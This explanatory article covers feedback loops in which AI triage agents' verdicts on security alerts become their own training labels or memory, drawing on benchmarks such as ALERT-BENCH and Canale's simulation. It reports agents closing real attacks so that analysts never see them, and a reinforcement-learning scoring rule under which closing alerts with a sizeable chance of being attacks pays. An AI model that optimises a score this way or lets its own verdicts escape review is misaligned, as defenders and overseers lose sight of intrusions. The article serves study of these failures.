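# AI systems that learn from their own biased outputs, and the case of cyber-intrusion alert triage

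## How a model's output can return to it as data

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data later used to shape or evaluate it. A lender's credit model, for example, may learn about repayment only from the applicants it approved. A police forecasting model may send patrols to a district and then count the offences those patrols record there. The cycle can preserve or enlarge a systematic error in the model, and because the same data is often used to evaluate the model, its recorded accuracy may stay high. Organisations now use AI agents (programs built around a language model that can search for information and act on it) for two kinds of work in which such cycles form easily: judging which computer-security alerts are dangerous, and deciding where scarce staff hours go in a crisis. Security alerts are the simpler case to start with, because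 each one ends in a yes-or-no verdict and leaves a written record.

### The life of an alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Intrusion detection systems examine network traffic, and software on each laptop and server records what runs there. A central log system, the SIEM (security information and event management), gathers these records, applies rules to them, and raises an alert when a rule matches. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts make the first judgement, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work. Tier 1 analysts are often junior staff, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations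 Centers* (2025).

That first judgement, whether to close the alert as harmless or escalate it for investigation, is called alert triage. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) write that analysts at operational scale process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that a closed alert "may receive no further review". Very few alerts are linked to true attacks. In one large security operations centre (SOC) that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the share was about 0.01% of daily alerts.

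The running example is an invented alert. A hospital runs its nightly backup under a dedicated account. One night at 02:14, that account signs in to the patient-records server from a computer it has never used before, and a rule written for this pattern raises an alert. The usual cause is that an administrator has moved the backup job to a new machine, but this time an intruder has stolen the password. A triage model compares the alert with earlier ones, finds it similar, and closes it as harmless.

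The closure is a missed attack (a false negative), because a real attack caused the alert and the model closed it. If the model had escalated one of the dull cases as an attack, that would have been a false alarm (a false positive). Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, who questioned SOC practitioners about the quality of their tools, found that most so-called false positives are benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly and the activity had a legitimate explanation. The text of the backup-account alert therefore can't show whether the activity was legitimate, and somebody has to find out whether the job moved. The two errors also have different consequences. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *REFINE*, from work on a large company's SOC, that a harmless alert left open merely stays in the human queue, while a missed attack may leave an intrusion running.

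### Labels, baselines and bias

A label is the recorded answer for a case, here "attack" or "harmless", used to train a model or to score it. Retraining means fitting the model again on a newer set of labelled cases. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish an alert's true label from the label an analyst assigns to it, and a working security operations centre (SOC) mostly has only the assigned one. The labels that Chen and colleagues used are analysts' daily closures and escalations, "rather than a universal ground truth", and they accept that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently.

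The objective baseline is the true rate or answer, measured using labels that people assign without seeing or relying on the model's verdicts. Bias is a systematic deviation of the model's outputs from that baseline, in one direction or against one kind of case. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, also distinguishes systematic distortion from random error, which balances out on average. NIST recognises systemic and human bias too, but the statistical kind described here is the one to measure for alerts.

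The objective baseline has to come from outside the ticket archive. Suppose the hospital's rule raises 1,000 backup-account alerts in a year, and intruders cause ten of them. The model escalates four of the ten and closes everything else. Measured against the objective baseline, it has missed 60% of the attacks, and its escalations imply an attack rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%. But if the archive records every closure as "harmless" and nobody corrects it, the archive will contain four attacks, all escalated, and 996 harmless alerts, all closed, and the model will get a perfect score on those labels.

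Archived human verdicts are not a safe source for the baseline either. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) used 74,909 production alerts, all with analyst verdicts, and about half of the verdicts were "threat". Different organisations and different meanings of "attack" probably explain some of the gap between that share and one in ten thousand. The gap also reflects selection. Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute the high share to their use of alerts the SIEM had already raised, rather than raw traffic.

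### Three routes back into the system

The closed backup-account alert can return to the model by a label route, an attention route and a history route.

A model's output can return to it as a training label. The ticket archive stores the closed alert as "backup account, new computer, 02:14, harmless." Some months later, engineers retrain the model on the archive, and it learns the intrusion as an example of harmless activity. Training on old tickets is normal practice. *CORTEX* (2025) describes classical triage automation as learning from prior analyst decisions, and gives the example of AACT, which imitates analysts to close benign alerts automatically. A model trained on tickets that people closed copies their decisions, including their mistakes. Once the system writes closures into the same field, the next model copies the system's decisions too. Repeated rounds can produce error amplification,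 in which errors grow as models relearn them as correct answers.

Retraining in this wide sense need not change the model's parameters. The agent that Chen and colleagues built follows written triage instructions, and when performance slips, the system rebuilds those instructions from the latest window of production records. Their design includes sample checks of alerts the agent has closed. The paper does not specify whether the records used for rebuilding include the agent's own closures. If they do, this part of the design forms a loop.

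**The attention route.** Because the model closed the alert, nobody phoned the backup administrator and learned the one fact that contradicts the model's verdict. Similarly, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but it knows that the answer is missing. In the hospital's archive, the unchecked alert looks like one that was investigated and found harmless.

Outside events sometimes lead to a correction. If the intruder encrypts the server and demands a ransom, investigators will trace the attack back to the 02:14 sign-in and may correct the ticket. A theft of records that nobody notices prompts no investigation. The errors most likely to remain in the archive are therefore those whose consequences went unnoticed.

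**The history route.** A week later, the same account signs in from the same unfamiliar computer. An AI agent searches past tickets, finds last week's closure and takes it as evidence that the pattern is normal. This requires no retraining, so the effect can begin with the next alert. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes the general cycle, in which an agent retrieves a wrong record that influences its current task, then stores the result, which can pass the error to later tasks.

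Deleting a faulty record from an agent's memory may not remove the error for good. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that store their past actions and also the general rules they infer from them. A faulty rule, such as "backup-account sign-ins from new computers are routine", guides new actions, which are then logged in memory. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from that log. The paper's term for this is error reproduction. The experiments used simulated household, shopping and science tasks, and memory did not always hurt performance. On the science tasks, agents built on Llama-4-Scout solved 9.4% of unseen problems with no memory across tasks, 20.0% with stored actions, and only 7.2% with both stored actions and inferred rules. With Gemma-4-31B, the same combination raised success from 44.2% to 56.3%. How far these results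 apply to security tickets is an open question.

### The five published loops

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) set out the standard vocabulary in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They describe an automated decision as a chain of steps: a case arrives, someone measures its features, a model makes a prediction, a decision follows, and an outcome appears. They then classify feedback loops by which link in the chain the decision alters.

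| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which people or cases come before the model at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so new training data comes from native speakers |
| Individual | The real characteristics of the person | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | A measurement that the model takes as input | A loan raises the borrower's credit score after repayment and lowers it after default |
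| Outcome | The result itself, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate, set because the model predicted default, makes default more likely |
| Machine-learning model | The data that later trains or tests the model | A hiring model learns about skills only from the candidates the firm hired |

Pagan and colleagues do not discuss intrusion alerts, so applying their scheme to a SOC takes some inference. The label route and the attention route both belong to the machine-learning model loop, because the verdict determines what the training data contains. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe that loop as a system retraining or evaluating itself on instances it has already classified, which closely matches the label route. The label route does not fit the outcome loop, because the model's verdict changes only the record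 of the event, not whether the intruder was in the server. The history route is a feature loop, since an earlier verdict alters the model's input while the model stays fixed.

A feature loop can be hard to detect. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the category that the SIEM gave each alert predicted the analyst's verdict almost perfectly. In about 99.5% of pairs of one threat and one harmless alert, the category alone ranked the threat higher. Ghifiardi and Rachman checked the code and found that fixed rules turn the category into a model input, so the verdicts were not copied directly. They could not rule out that engineers had revised the categories in light of past verdicts, and they recommend auditing whether categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

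The other loops also occur around a SOC. When analysts switch off a noisy rule, the model stops receiving a whole class of alerts, which is a sampling loop. Intruders who learn that nobody checks backup accounts will use them more. This resembles what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial individual loop. In their example, there are too few inspectors to cover a set of sites, and incidents rise at the uninspected ones.

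Retraining alone does not create a loop. By the same paper's definition, the machine-learning model loop is absent if each case and its label enter the data regardless of the decision. The hospital would meet that condition if people investigated every alert, or a random sample, without seeing the model's verdict. Adding every closed alert to the archive as "harmless" would not be enough, because the data would include every case but the labels would still come from the model.

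Feedback loops can shrink a bias as well as amplify it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and the second group fell from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps, partly because the simulation assumed that newcomers resemble existing users. In the feature version, the system initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this error had disappeared after 50,000 steps because the loop kept supplying accurate information about what users wanted. In alert triage, the loop gets no such information from alerts that nobody investigates.

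Researchers have tested remedies for such loops mostly in recommender systems. Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies in which researchers tried to reduce bias over repeated rounds, and 22 of those studies concerned these systems.

### Feedback and ordinary drift

Drift is a change over time in how a model's outputs relate to the objective baseline, and it can occur without a feedback loop. Chen and colleagues measured a clear case in alerts about suspicious access to stored Windows credentials. Their agent's accuracy fell from 0.907 on an earlier set of alerts to 0.537 on a later one, although one rule produced most of the alerts in both. For reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions, the company had installed new security software and staff had begun using new applications. As a result, 87.7% of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier set. The agent correctly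 closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. It missed no attacks in the later set, so its errors there were all false alarms.

Most definitions of "concept drift", the usual technical term, cover any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and answers without distinguishing what changed in the process behind them, as Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, observes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) separates "intrinsic" drift, which has other sources, from "performative" drift, which the model induces. For the performative kind it writes

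(Xᵢ₊₁, Yᵢ₊₁) ~ D(P | θᵢ),

where P is the current pattern linking inputs to answers and θᵢ stands for the model now in use: the next round of data depends on which model is running. Both kinds can occur together. The practical test is a counterfactual one, whether next month's data would look different if the model had decided otherwise.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give hospital examples. An ageing population changes the patients whether or not a model exists. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and so bring about the death it predicted; one that predicts readmission may prompt a follow-up visit that prevents it. In both of these cases the model changes what happens to patients. The label and history routes can leave the world exactly as it was and change only its record, which is harder to notice. The standard measure of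 loss under feedback, which Fybish and Susnjak set out, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

the average error ℓ of model θ on the data that its own deployment produces. If the label inside z is a copy of the model's verdict, the comparison is between the verdict and itself, and the measured loss is zero however many attacks the model has missed.

Retraining on recent data is a sensible way to adapt to new software and new staff habits. It is less suited to correcting a feedback loop, because recent data has the highest concentration of the model's own verdicts.

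### Why autonomy matters

How concentrated they are depends on how many verdicts people check. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the alert pipeline of a very large technology company. In one version, the model could close an alert on its own if it judged the alert harmless with a confidence of at least 0.7. A stricter version required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9, which leaves more alerts for people.

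Assume, for illustration, that a SOC receives 100 alerts a day, that people once checked all of them and now check eight, and that every verdict becomes a label. If people check a fraction h of new alerts, the share of the archive that the model wrote alone is

s = (1 − h) × new labels ÷ (old human labels + new labels).

With h = 0.08, the model writes 92% of each day's labels. An archive that began with a year of human labels is 46% model-written after one year of automatic operation. If engineers retrain on only the latest 90 days to keep up with ordinary drift, the model-written share of the training data reaches 92% within three months.

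The eight daily reviews help only if they yield independent labels, which depends partly on which alerts people see. If the model escalated all eight, reviewers can correct its false alarms, but no one sees the alerts it closed, including the backup-account alert.

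## How AI agents triage intrusion alerts, and which attacks they miss

The harm from unread closures depends on how often an agent closes an alert about a real attack. Researchers can measure this before any feedback starts by giving an agent alerts whose true labels they know. Several groups did so in 2026, and their agents missed between almost none and 70% of the attacks, depending on the model, the method and the task.

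### What a triage agent does

In a triage agent, the program around the language model shows it the alert, runs the log searches that it requests, and returns the results. For the hospital's backup-account alert, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the alert: which account, which server, what time, which rule.
2. It searches the logs, for example for everything else the unfamiliar computer did that night.
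3. It gathers context, such as who owns the computer and where the backup account normally signs in from.
4. It chooses further searches in light of the results, until it has enough for a verdict or reaches a limit on searches.
5. It gives a verdict with a written justification, and the program closes the alert or escalates it.

Unlike older classifiers, which receive a fixed set of inputs, an agent selects much of its own evidence, so it can misread a record or never find it. The logs may also not contain the deciding fact. Tsegai and colleagues point out that approved maintenance and change records would settle some ambiguous events, but the agents they tested could search only the SIEM and a list of machines. In the hospital, an agent with those tools could not find out whether an administrator had moved the backup job.

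### Adoption by late 2026

The main argument for handing triage to AI is that analysts receive more alerts than they can investigate, so the realistic alternative is often no investigation at all. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert.

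AI is common in SOCs, though much of its use is informal. In Crowley (2026), *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, which covers 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Most used them individually, without consistent checks on the output. Vendors' surveys report more organised use. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents had deployed AI in the SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. In the Dropzone survey, 39% had AI in full production, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations.

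None of these figures gives the share of alerts that AI closes without human involvement. An "autonomous investigation" can end in a closed ticket or in a draft that an analyst reads and signs. Full closure is probably rarer, but the survey data don't show which outcome is more common.

### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, to test agents on a whole investigation, including deciding what to search for. They took four days of recorded activity from an enterprise network under a multi-stage attack and replayed it into a working SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in production. The recordings came with notes on which events belonged to the attack, so each alert had an independent label that the agents could not see.

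The test used 1,247 of these alerts, of which 225 were related to attacks. The other 1,022 were harmless, mostly successful email logins, generic intrusion-detection events and routine encrypted connections. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same search tools and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The counts below are calculated from the rates and scores they report.

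| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after seeing the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a review of its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
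| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that it writes and answers itself | 158 | 69 |

Direct-Prompt missed the fewest attacks (40.4%) and Chain-of-Verification missed the most (70.2%). Extra computation did not help, since Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,000 tokens (word fragments) per alert and Direct-Prompt about 5,000. Direct-Prompt was still right on 92.6% of all alerts, because most alerts were harmless and it closed nearly all of those.

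Most of the missed attacks could have been recognised. Of the 225, 199 were escalated by at least one method, and only three had a log line that matched one from harmless activity in everything but its time and process number. The investigation records help to explain the other misses.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

Agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it shows only that one query matched nothing. In the hospital, an agent might search for malware warnings from the unfamiliar computer and find none because that computer runs no security software. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For harmless alerts, the closure rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between these two cases in any method.

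Closing an alert after an investigation finds nothing is usually correct. Across the five methods, 937 of these closures (82%) were correct and 211 were missed attacks. The success rate is this high because so many alerts are harmless, and it would be higher in a SOC where attacks are rarer. Empty searches explain only part of the problem, since 391 of the 602 missed attacks across all methods came after the agent had found at least one record.

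Longer investigations gave more opportunities for a search to fail. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results. This association doesn't prove cause, because harder alerts may produce more empty searches. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers (85 and 79) of the 120 attack alerts where both found records, which suggests that the searching mattered.

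Asking the agent to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised the agent's false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly turned escalations into closures, and the number of attacks the agent caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new record, so it was reinterpreting the same evidence.

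The agents also investigated no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. Closing should require more evidence, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again. In all five methods, the number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. Four of the five found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

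### The AIDA design

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, around these weaknesses. It divides the work among four roles that share a ledger, a record to which they can add entries but from which they cannot delete any:

- The Strategist decides what to search for and commits to a proposed verdict, citing the evidence.
- The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, failed or came back empty.
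- The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge decides, or orders another round of searching. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack, and may close only on positive evidence of harmlessness or after a sufficiently complete investigation.

AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) on the same 1,247 alerts with the same GPT-4.1. It averaged 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification.

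The debate between roles seems to have contributed little to the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, all of which would have escalated harmless alerts. In a smaller test with 54 attacks, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of them, the same as the full system. The other roles reduced false alarms. The gain in caught attacks probably came mainly from how the Strategist gathers evidence, including its instruction to treat an empty search as an unresolved gap.

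AIDA escalated 18.4% of alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks and needed escalation. Only about 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. At the same error rate, 10,000 harmless alerts would produce about 117 escalations, so in a SOC with very few attacks, false alarms would make up almost the whole queue.

The larger weakness is the narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from web reconnaissance, in which an intruder probes a website for hidden directories or weaknesses in WordPress. AIDA missed four of the other five: all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about privilege escalation, where an intruder gains administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are the only evidence in this scenario about attacks other than web reconnaissance. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA's instructions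 using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

A second, smaller scenario with more varied attacks gave similar results. Among 337 alerts, AIDA missed one of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms. In the missed case, the Strategist searched for a web path that occurred only once in a long scan, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same limited evidence and agreed with the Strategist.

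Results also depended heavily on the model. On a common set of 300 alerts, AIDA running on the small Qwen3.5 9B matched the GPT-4.1 version. With GPT-OSS 120B, it missed 39% of the attacks. With Gemma 4 31B, it missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms.

### SIABench and the effect of task design

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) reported much better scores for language models tested on 135 network alerts in the SIABench benchmark. On a first set of 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. On a second set of 35, they scored 97.1% and 88.57%. Over both sets, GPT-5 missed three of 55 attacks and raised no false alarms, while Claude missed one attack and raised seven false alarms.

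Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. In SIABench, every alert came with a recording of network traffic, cut to about 10,000 packets, and the agent had to say whether the alert was real. It could inspect the recording with any tool it liked, but someone had already chosen the relevant evidence. An ALERT-BENCH agent started with only the alert and had to find the evidence in several days of logs from many machines. Many SIABench attacks, such as traffic floods and repeated password guessing, also leave plenty of traces in a short recording.

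The models differed too. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are newer than GPT-4.1, and no model took both triage tests, so we can't tell from the results whether the models or the tasks explain the difference. Jajodia and colleagues found some evidence that the task matters when they gave the same models 25 full incident investigations, with 229 questions in all. On average, Claude answered 81.7% of an incident's questions correctly, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 did so in five. One failure often led to others. For example, an agent that could not extract a malicious file could not answer later questions about it.

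The second set of triage alerts contained only five attacks, and each of the four models tested on it missed one, so each model's 20% miss rate there reflects a single case. The smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, mainly erred by raising false alarms. Across both sets, it treated 34 of 80 harmless alerts as attacks and missed eight of the 55 real attacks.

### Automatic closure and containment

Canale's November 2026 simulation tested a newer model, Gemini 4, in a setting closer to a live alert queue. Earlier stages of the pipeline combined related signals into alerts and detected 39 attacks over two simulated days. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events and some details about the people and machines involved.

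Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, which left analysts with no sign of them. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, missed 17 the same way. An agent version of Gemini 4 that could run its own searches missed nine, but it let through nearly three times as many false alarms as the version without searches.

The best protection was to limit which alerts the model could close. In Canale's full pipeline, severe or high-risk alerts went straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, only 25 of 127 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it erased none of them. In three new periods, it erased four attacks.

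Training can strengthen the tendency to close. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1. Sending an alert to a person earned 0 if it was harmless and 0.5 if it was an attack. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, the expected scores are

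closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
sending to a person: 0.5p

so closing pays whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximised this score would close an alert with a 35% chance of being a real attack.

The trained models' results were consistent with this arithmetic. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types absent from its training data before reinforcement learning, and between 43% and 86% afterwards in six training runs. Most of these closures involved staff using emergency access rights when there was no emergency. Like the backup-account intrusion, these attacks use valid credentials and look like ordinary work. Canale treats the scoring rule as only a possible explanation, because a fivefold penalty for closing attacks had mixed effects.

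The same simulation compared human review with automatic containment, which isolates a machine or account to stop an attack. The automatic system isolated the target when the model classified an alert as an attack with at least 0.8 confidence, closed alerts the model classified as benign, and sent the rest to a person.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
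| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped roughly half as many attacks. It took 16 actions a day, two of which affected harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with a technical incident. The speed comparison somewhat overstates automation's advantage, because the median time for automatic containment covers only the 17 attacks it contained. Canale also drew the human delays from an assumed distribution instead of timing real analysts. The simulated company of 200 people faced about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would. With fewer real attacks, a larger share of automatic actions would affect harmless activity.

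### An AI companion in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) is a field study that describes fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked as Tier 1 analysts and built an AI "companion". The companion searched the SOC's systems and wrote a report on each ticket, but it could not close tickets or change anything on the network. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. It ran on local hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model.

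Six analysts used the companion on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts reused some or all of its text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. They often accepted the evidence it collected and made the decision themselves. The three main users estimated that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but the study had no record of how long the work took without it.

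In this SOC, when the companion and the analysts visibly disagreed, the companion tended to be too suspicious. In all seven outright conflicts, the companion had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues count one as a clear AI error and the other six as matters of judgement. The companion also marked 40 tickets "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of these involved the same kind of Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often set these up on the university network, but the companion had no tool that could provide this information.

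These results cannot give a miss rate. Analysts chose which tickets to bring to the companion, and they had read its report before deciding. Nobody re-examined the tickets independently.

### The direction of the initial error

In the two tests closest to an unsupervised alert queue, agents were much more likely to misjudge an attack than a harmless alert. Direct-Prompt missed 40.4% of attacks in ALERT-BENCH and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless alerts. Gemini 4 erased 31% of detected attacks in Canale's simulation and passed on about 10% of the false alarms. GPT-4o-mini and the university companion were more likely to misjudge harmless alerts, so the tendency depends on the model and on how much evidence the system requires before it closes an alert. AIDA removed most of the missed attacks without changing the model.

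When attacks are rare, a high miss rate can have almost no effect on overall accuracy. Suppose that one alert in 10,000 is an attack and an agent has Direct-Prompt's error rates. For every 10,000 alerts, it would raise about ten false alarms and miss 0.4 attacks on average, so its accuracy would be about 99.9%. An agent that closed every alert without reading it would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

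Reviewers correct only the alerts that reach them, so even an agent that raised false alarms and missed attacks equally often would leave a record that leaned towards "harmless", and later verdicts may draw on that record. Having analysts read every draft may not fully prevent this. The published counts from the university SOC imply that analysts overturned or softened eight of the companion's 30 "malicious" verdicts and accepted all 38 of its "benign" ones. Those 38 tickets may well have been harmless, but only a check such as a blind audit could establish that.

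## When a model's verdicts become its training labels

A record that leans towards "harmless" does further damage when engineers train the next model on it. The amount of damage depends mainly on how far each model's outputs depart from its training data, and on how many new labels come from people who decided without the model. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, described this cycle mathematically, proved a limit on how far the bias can grow, and tested the limit on images and text.

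### The retraining cycle

People label n₀ cases, and engineers train a first model on them. In every later round, the dataset gains m new cases with human labels and k new cases with labels from the current model. Engineers then train a new model from scratch on everything collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto were thinking of photo tags on the internet. Some people write their own tags and others accept an automatic suggestion, and a company that later collects the photos can't tell which tags people wrote themselves. A ticket archive has the same problem if it doesn't record whether a person or the model reached each verdict.

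The human labels in this scheme always follow the true pattern, so they count as independent labels. The mix of incoming cases also stays the same from round to round. Neither assumption holds exactly in a SOC, where analysts make mistakes and both software and intruders change. Those changes would cause drift in addition to any effect of feedback.

The scheme reduces bias to a single number, such as the share of alerts with the label "attack". Amplification in round t is

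|E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, fₜ(x))]|,

where x is a case, y is its true label, fₜ(x) is the label from that round's model, and φ is the property of interest. If φ is 1 for "attack" and 0 for "harmless", the formula gives the gap between the true attack rate and the rate the model reports. A bad model can still score zero, because a missed attack and a false alarm cancel out.

### Why choosing the likeliest answer amplifies bias

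Suppose a dataset contains photos of women who work in health care. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. The best guess for any photo is "nurse", so a model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photo "nurse". If these new photos double the size of the dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at about 67%.

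The sampling model is right only 56% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓), compared with 67% for the model that always answers "nurse". An engineer who compares the two on accuracy alone will therefore pick the second, which distorts the data.

The text of a backup-account alert leaves the same kind of uncertainty. If 1% of these alerts are intrusions and the text can't show which, a model that always gives the most likely answer will close them all, and the archive will record no attacks. If the model instead sampled its answers and escalated a random 1%, the recorded rate would be correct, but the hospital would catch only one intrusion in a hundred.

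### The limit on amplification

The proof relies on a property called uniform faithfulness, which Taori and Hashimoto (2022) called consistent calibration in an earlier version of the paper. A training method has this property, with error δ, if the bias of the model it produces is on average within δ of the bias in the training labels, however those labels are distributed over the same kinds of cases. Because the model is compared with its training labels and not with the truth, a model that reproduces wrong labels still meets this condition. The property differs from calibration in the usual sense, where a model that reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time.

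Let b be the gap between the training data and the objective baseline. A model trained on that data has a gap of at most b + δ. In the next round, the m human labels have a gap of zero and the k model labels have a gap of at most b + δ. If the dataset then holds n cases in total,

new b ≤ [(n − m) × b + k × δ] ÷ n.

The human labels reduce the gap by mb/n and the model labels add up to kδ/n. These two effects balance when b = (k/m) × δ, and a dataset that starts with no gap can never pass that point. Adding the model's own error δ gives the limit:

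amplification ≤ (m + k)/m × δ.

The multiplier is 1 divided by the human share of new labels. It is 2 when people supply half of the labels, 5 when they supply a fifth, and unlimited when they supply none. In a SOC where people check eight of every 100 alerts, it is 12.5, provided the eight are a random sample and the reviewers can't see the model's verdicts.

The result holds for any number of rounds, but it is an upper bound, not a forecast. It requires that δ not grow with the dataset, and for simplicity the proof treats each round's dataset as a fresh draw. A model that gives the most likely answer can still have a small δ if most cases are clear. Taori and Hashimoto also rely on a conjecture from earlier work that classifiers that fit their training data exactly tend to reproduce its label proportions within groups of cases they can tell apart. This would explain why some ordinary image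 classifiers behave almost like samplers.

### Experiments with images, roles and text

Feedback was mildest in image classification. Taori and Hashimoto used a large set of synthetic images, adjusted so that half showed dogs and the rest were spread over nine other classes. They began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. The share of "dog" predictions rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

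Accuracy rose in both runs, by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the training set had grown tenfold and most of the model's labels were right. So a rising accuracy score, even if measured correctly, doesn't rule out a growing bias. The observed bias stayed well below the theoretical limit. In a harsher test, the researchers cut each round's training set back to 50,000 images so that δ would not shrink, and the bias grew more and came closer to the limit.

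Role-labelling, in which a model names the activity in a photo and the people or objects involved, gave a much worse result. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities associated with women in the dataset. "Female" made up 70% of the true labels for these activities, but the first model already predicted it 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure had risen to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and to 95% when it supplied half.

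With δ at about 20 points, the long-run limits are 100 points and 40 points above the true rate. The predicted rate could exceed the true rate by at most 30 points, so neither limit ruled anything out. In the worse run, 20 of the 27 points of excess were present before any feedback, so the first model's error was the larger part of the problem. For activities associated with men, the predicted female share moved the other way, falling below 10% when the true share was 31%. An average over all the photos could have hidden much of both changes.

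The text experiment compared two ways of generating sentences with the same small language model, GPT-2. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, and nucleus sampling draws at random from the more likely words. The model completed sentences from web pages and learned from its own completions, which made up 80% of new examples. The number of quotation marks served as a rough measure of repetitive text, and human-written endings contained 0.1 on average. Over the experiment, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling.

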